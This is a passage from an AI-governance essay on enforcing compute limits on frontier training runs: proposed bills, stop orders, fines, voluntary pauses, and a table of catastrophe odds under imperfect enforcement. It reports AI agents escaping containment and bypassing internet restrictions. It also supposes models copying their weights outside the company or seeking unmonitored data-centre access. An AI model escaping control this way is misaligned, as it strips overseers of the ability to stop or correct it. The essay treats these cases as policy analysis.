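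Other proposed bills would take effect at different stages. Representative Ted Lieu's pending AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. Such an order would come too late if the incident were irreversible. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

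OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would give the government much less power over developers. A federal agency, CAISI, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Companies would also have to report critical incidents involving released models. In July, one of OpenAI's own unreleased models caused an incident that this requirement might not have covered.

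The White House Accord has no penalties. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). If the company in the example had signed it, the auditor might discover the run, which would help with the step that the government finds hardest to do alone. But the company could then ignore the auditor without breaking any law.

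### Making the order hold

An order to stop on day 50 would leave the company with a valuable, partly trained model. Developers save copies of a model's weights as training proceeds. By day 50 the training run would have used about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, already more than the limit, and the company could finish it from a saved copy in another 27 days. The government would have to find and seal or destroy the copies, and make sure that nobody resumed the run later or in another country. It would need continuing access to the company's computers, since a single inspection would only show that training had stopped on that day.

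Fines may be too small to deter developers from breaking a rule. In the earlier example, a leading model earned its developer $200 million a month, so finishing two months sooner was worth $400 million. If the developer had a yearly turnover of $20 billion, the EU's largest fine would be $600 million, and breaking the rule would pay unless the chance of that fine exceeded two-thirds. A Californian fine of $1 million would equal less than four hours of the model's earnings. Regulators can fine a company again for further violations, and investigations take up its time and damage its reputation, but enforcing a limit on training would require penalties closer to what a company would gain by breaking it. The race models suggest that a common rule would make cheating less tempting, because the company would have less to fear from its rivals.

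The developers' own pauses in 2026 show that stopping is technically easy. OpenAI interrupted some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

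OpenAI stopped another training run after an agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. The company also announced a wider pause in training and other work with its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). A frontier developer can evidently halt expensive work within days and survive the delay. This weakens the objection that nobody could interrupt a large training run without ruining it.

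These pauses are much weaker evidence of how a company would respond to an order. OpenAI and Anthropic already knew which work to stop, agreed that it should stop, and chose how far the pause went. They also had their own reasons to pause, since another escape could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws. Nobody had to find a hidden run, win an argument about definitions or monitor a company that wanted to continue. A company under a compulsory pause might claim that a run was safety research, or keep preparing data so that it could catch up afterwards. Each company could also end its voluntary pause whenever it was satisfied, so the pauses provide no example of a developer staying stopped against its will.

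An order also depends on the company being able to control its own models. In the July incident, agents escaped the environment meant to contain them, and the company took time to understand what had happened. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If a model could copy its weights to computers outside the company, an executive might honestly try to comply with the order and fail. This is a reason to act during training, before the model has tools and internet access.

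Finally, the government has to remain willing to enforce its order. Bloomberg notes that formal EU proceedings could worsen relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. A domestic regulator would also face pressure from investors, customers and officials who feared losing a lead to China. The most likely failure at this step may be a settlement in which the company pays a fine and keeps the model.

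### When one missed violation is too many

Most laws work even if some people who break them aren't caught. If tax inspectors miss a tenth of serious fraud, the state loses some money and can pursue the same people next year. A limit on dangerous AI needs more reliable enforcement, and how reliable depends on how dangerous each violation would be.

The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe if companies attempt ten forbidden training runs over several years, assuming the runs are independent.

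| Chance of stopping each run in time | If one in ten such runs would cause a catastrophe | If every such run would |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

A regulator that stops 90 percent of forbidden runs would probably still miss at least one. If one forbidden run in ten would be disastrous, that regulator removes most of the danger, but if every forbidden run would be disastrous, it leaves the world with a 65 percent chance of catastrophe. People who expect any violation to be fatal are therefore right to find ordinary enforcement inadequate, though those who expect most violations to be survivable still have good reason to want it.

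To stop 90 percent of the runs, a government has to succeed at each of the four steps more than 90 percent of the time, because a failure at any step lets the run continue. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the government stops only 66 percent of the runs. To stop 99 percent, each step would have to succeed about 99.75 percent of the time. Nothing in the record of 2026 comes near that level of reliability. The Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers, it was unclear whether the law covered others, and months later the Commission had not ordered anything.

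The calculation leaves out deterrence, which could matter more than interception. A company that expects to lose its model and see its managers prosecuted may never start a training run. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, a 32 percent chance of discovery was enough to make cheating unattractive. A government can usually threaten its own companies more credibly than it can threaten another state. Deterrence could reduce ten attempts to one or two, and an imperfect regulator would then have a much better chance of stopping them all.

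But deterrence works only on people who know that they are breaking the rule. A developer may obey every limit and still train a model that turns out more capable than expected. A larger fine wouldn't prevent this accident, because the developer wouldn't foresee it. The AI Futures Project wants companies to have plans for this case, and for catching a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to its own data centre. Outside assessors would have to believe that the company would follow those plans.

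A regulator can make a single miss less dangerous by setting the limit well below the level at which it expects disaster. If models became dangerous only at 10^27 operations, the company in the example could complete its secret run of 2 × 10^26 without causing a catastrophe, and the government could still punish it and improve its inspections. With the required compute halving every eight months, algorithmic progress would use up this tenfold margin in about 27 months. To preserve the margin, the regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would forbid more useful models and give more companies a reason to cheat or to campaign against the law.
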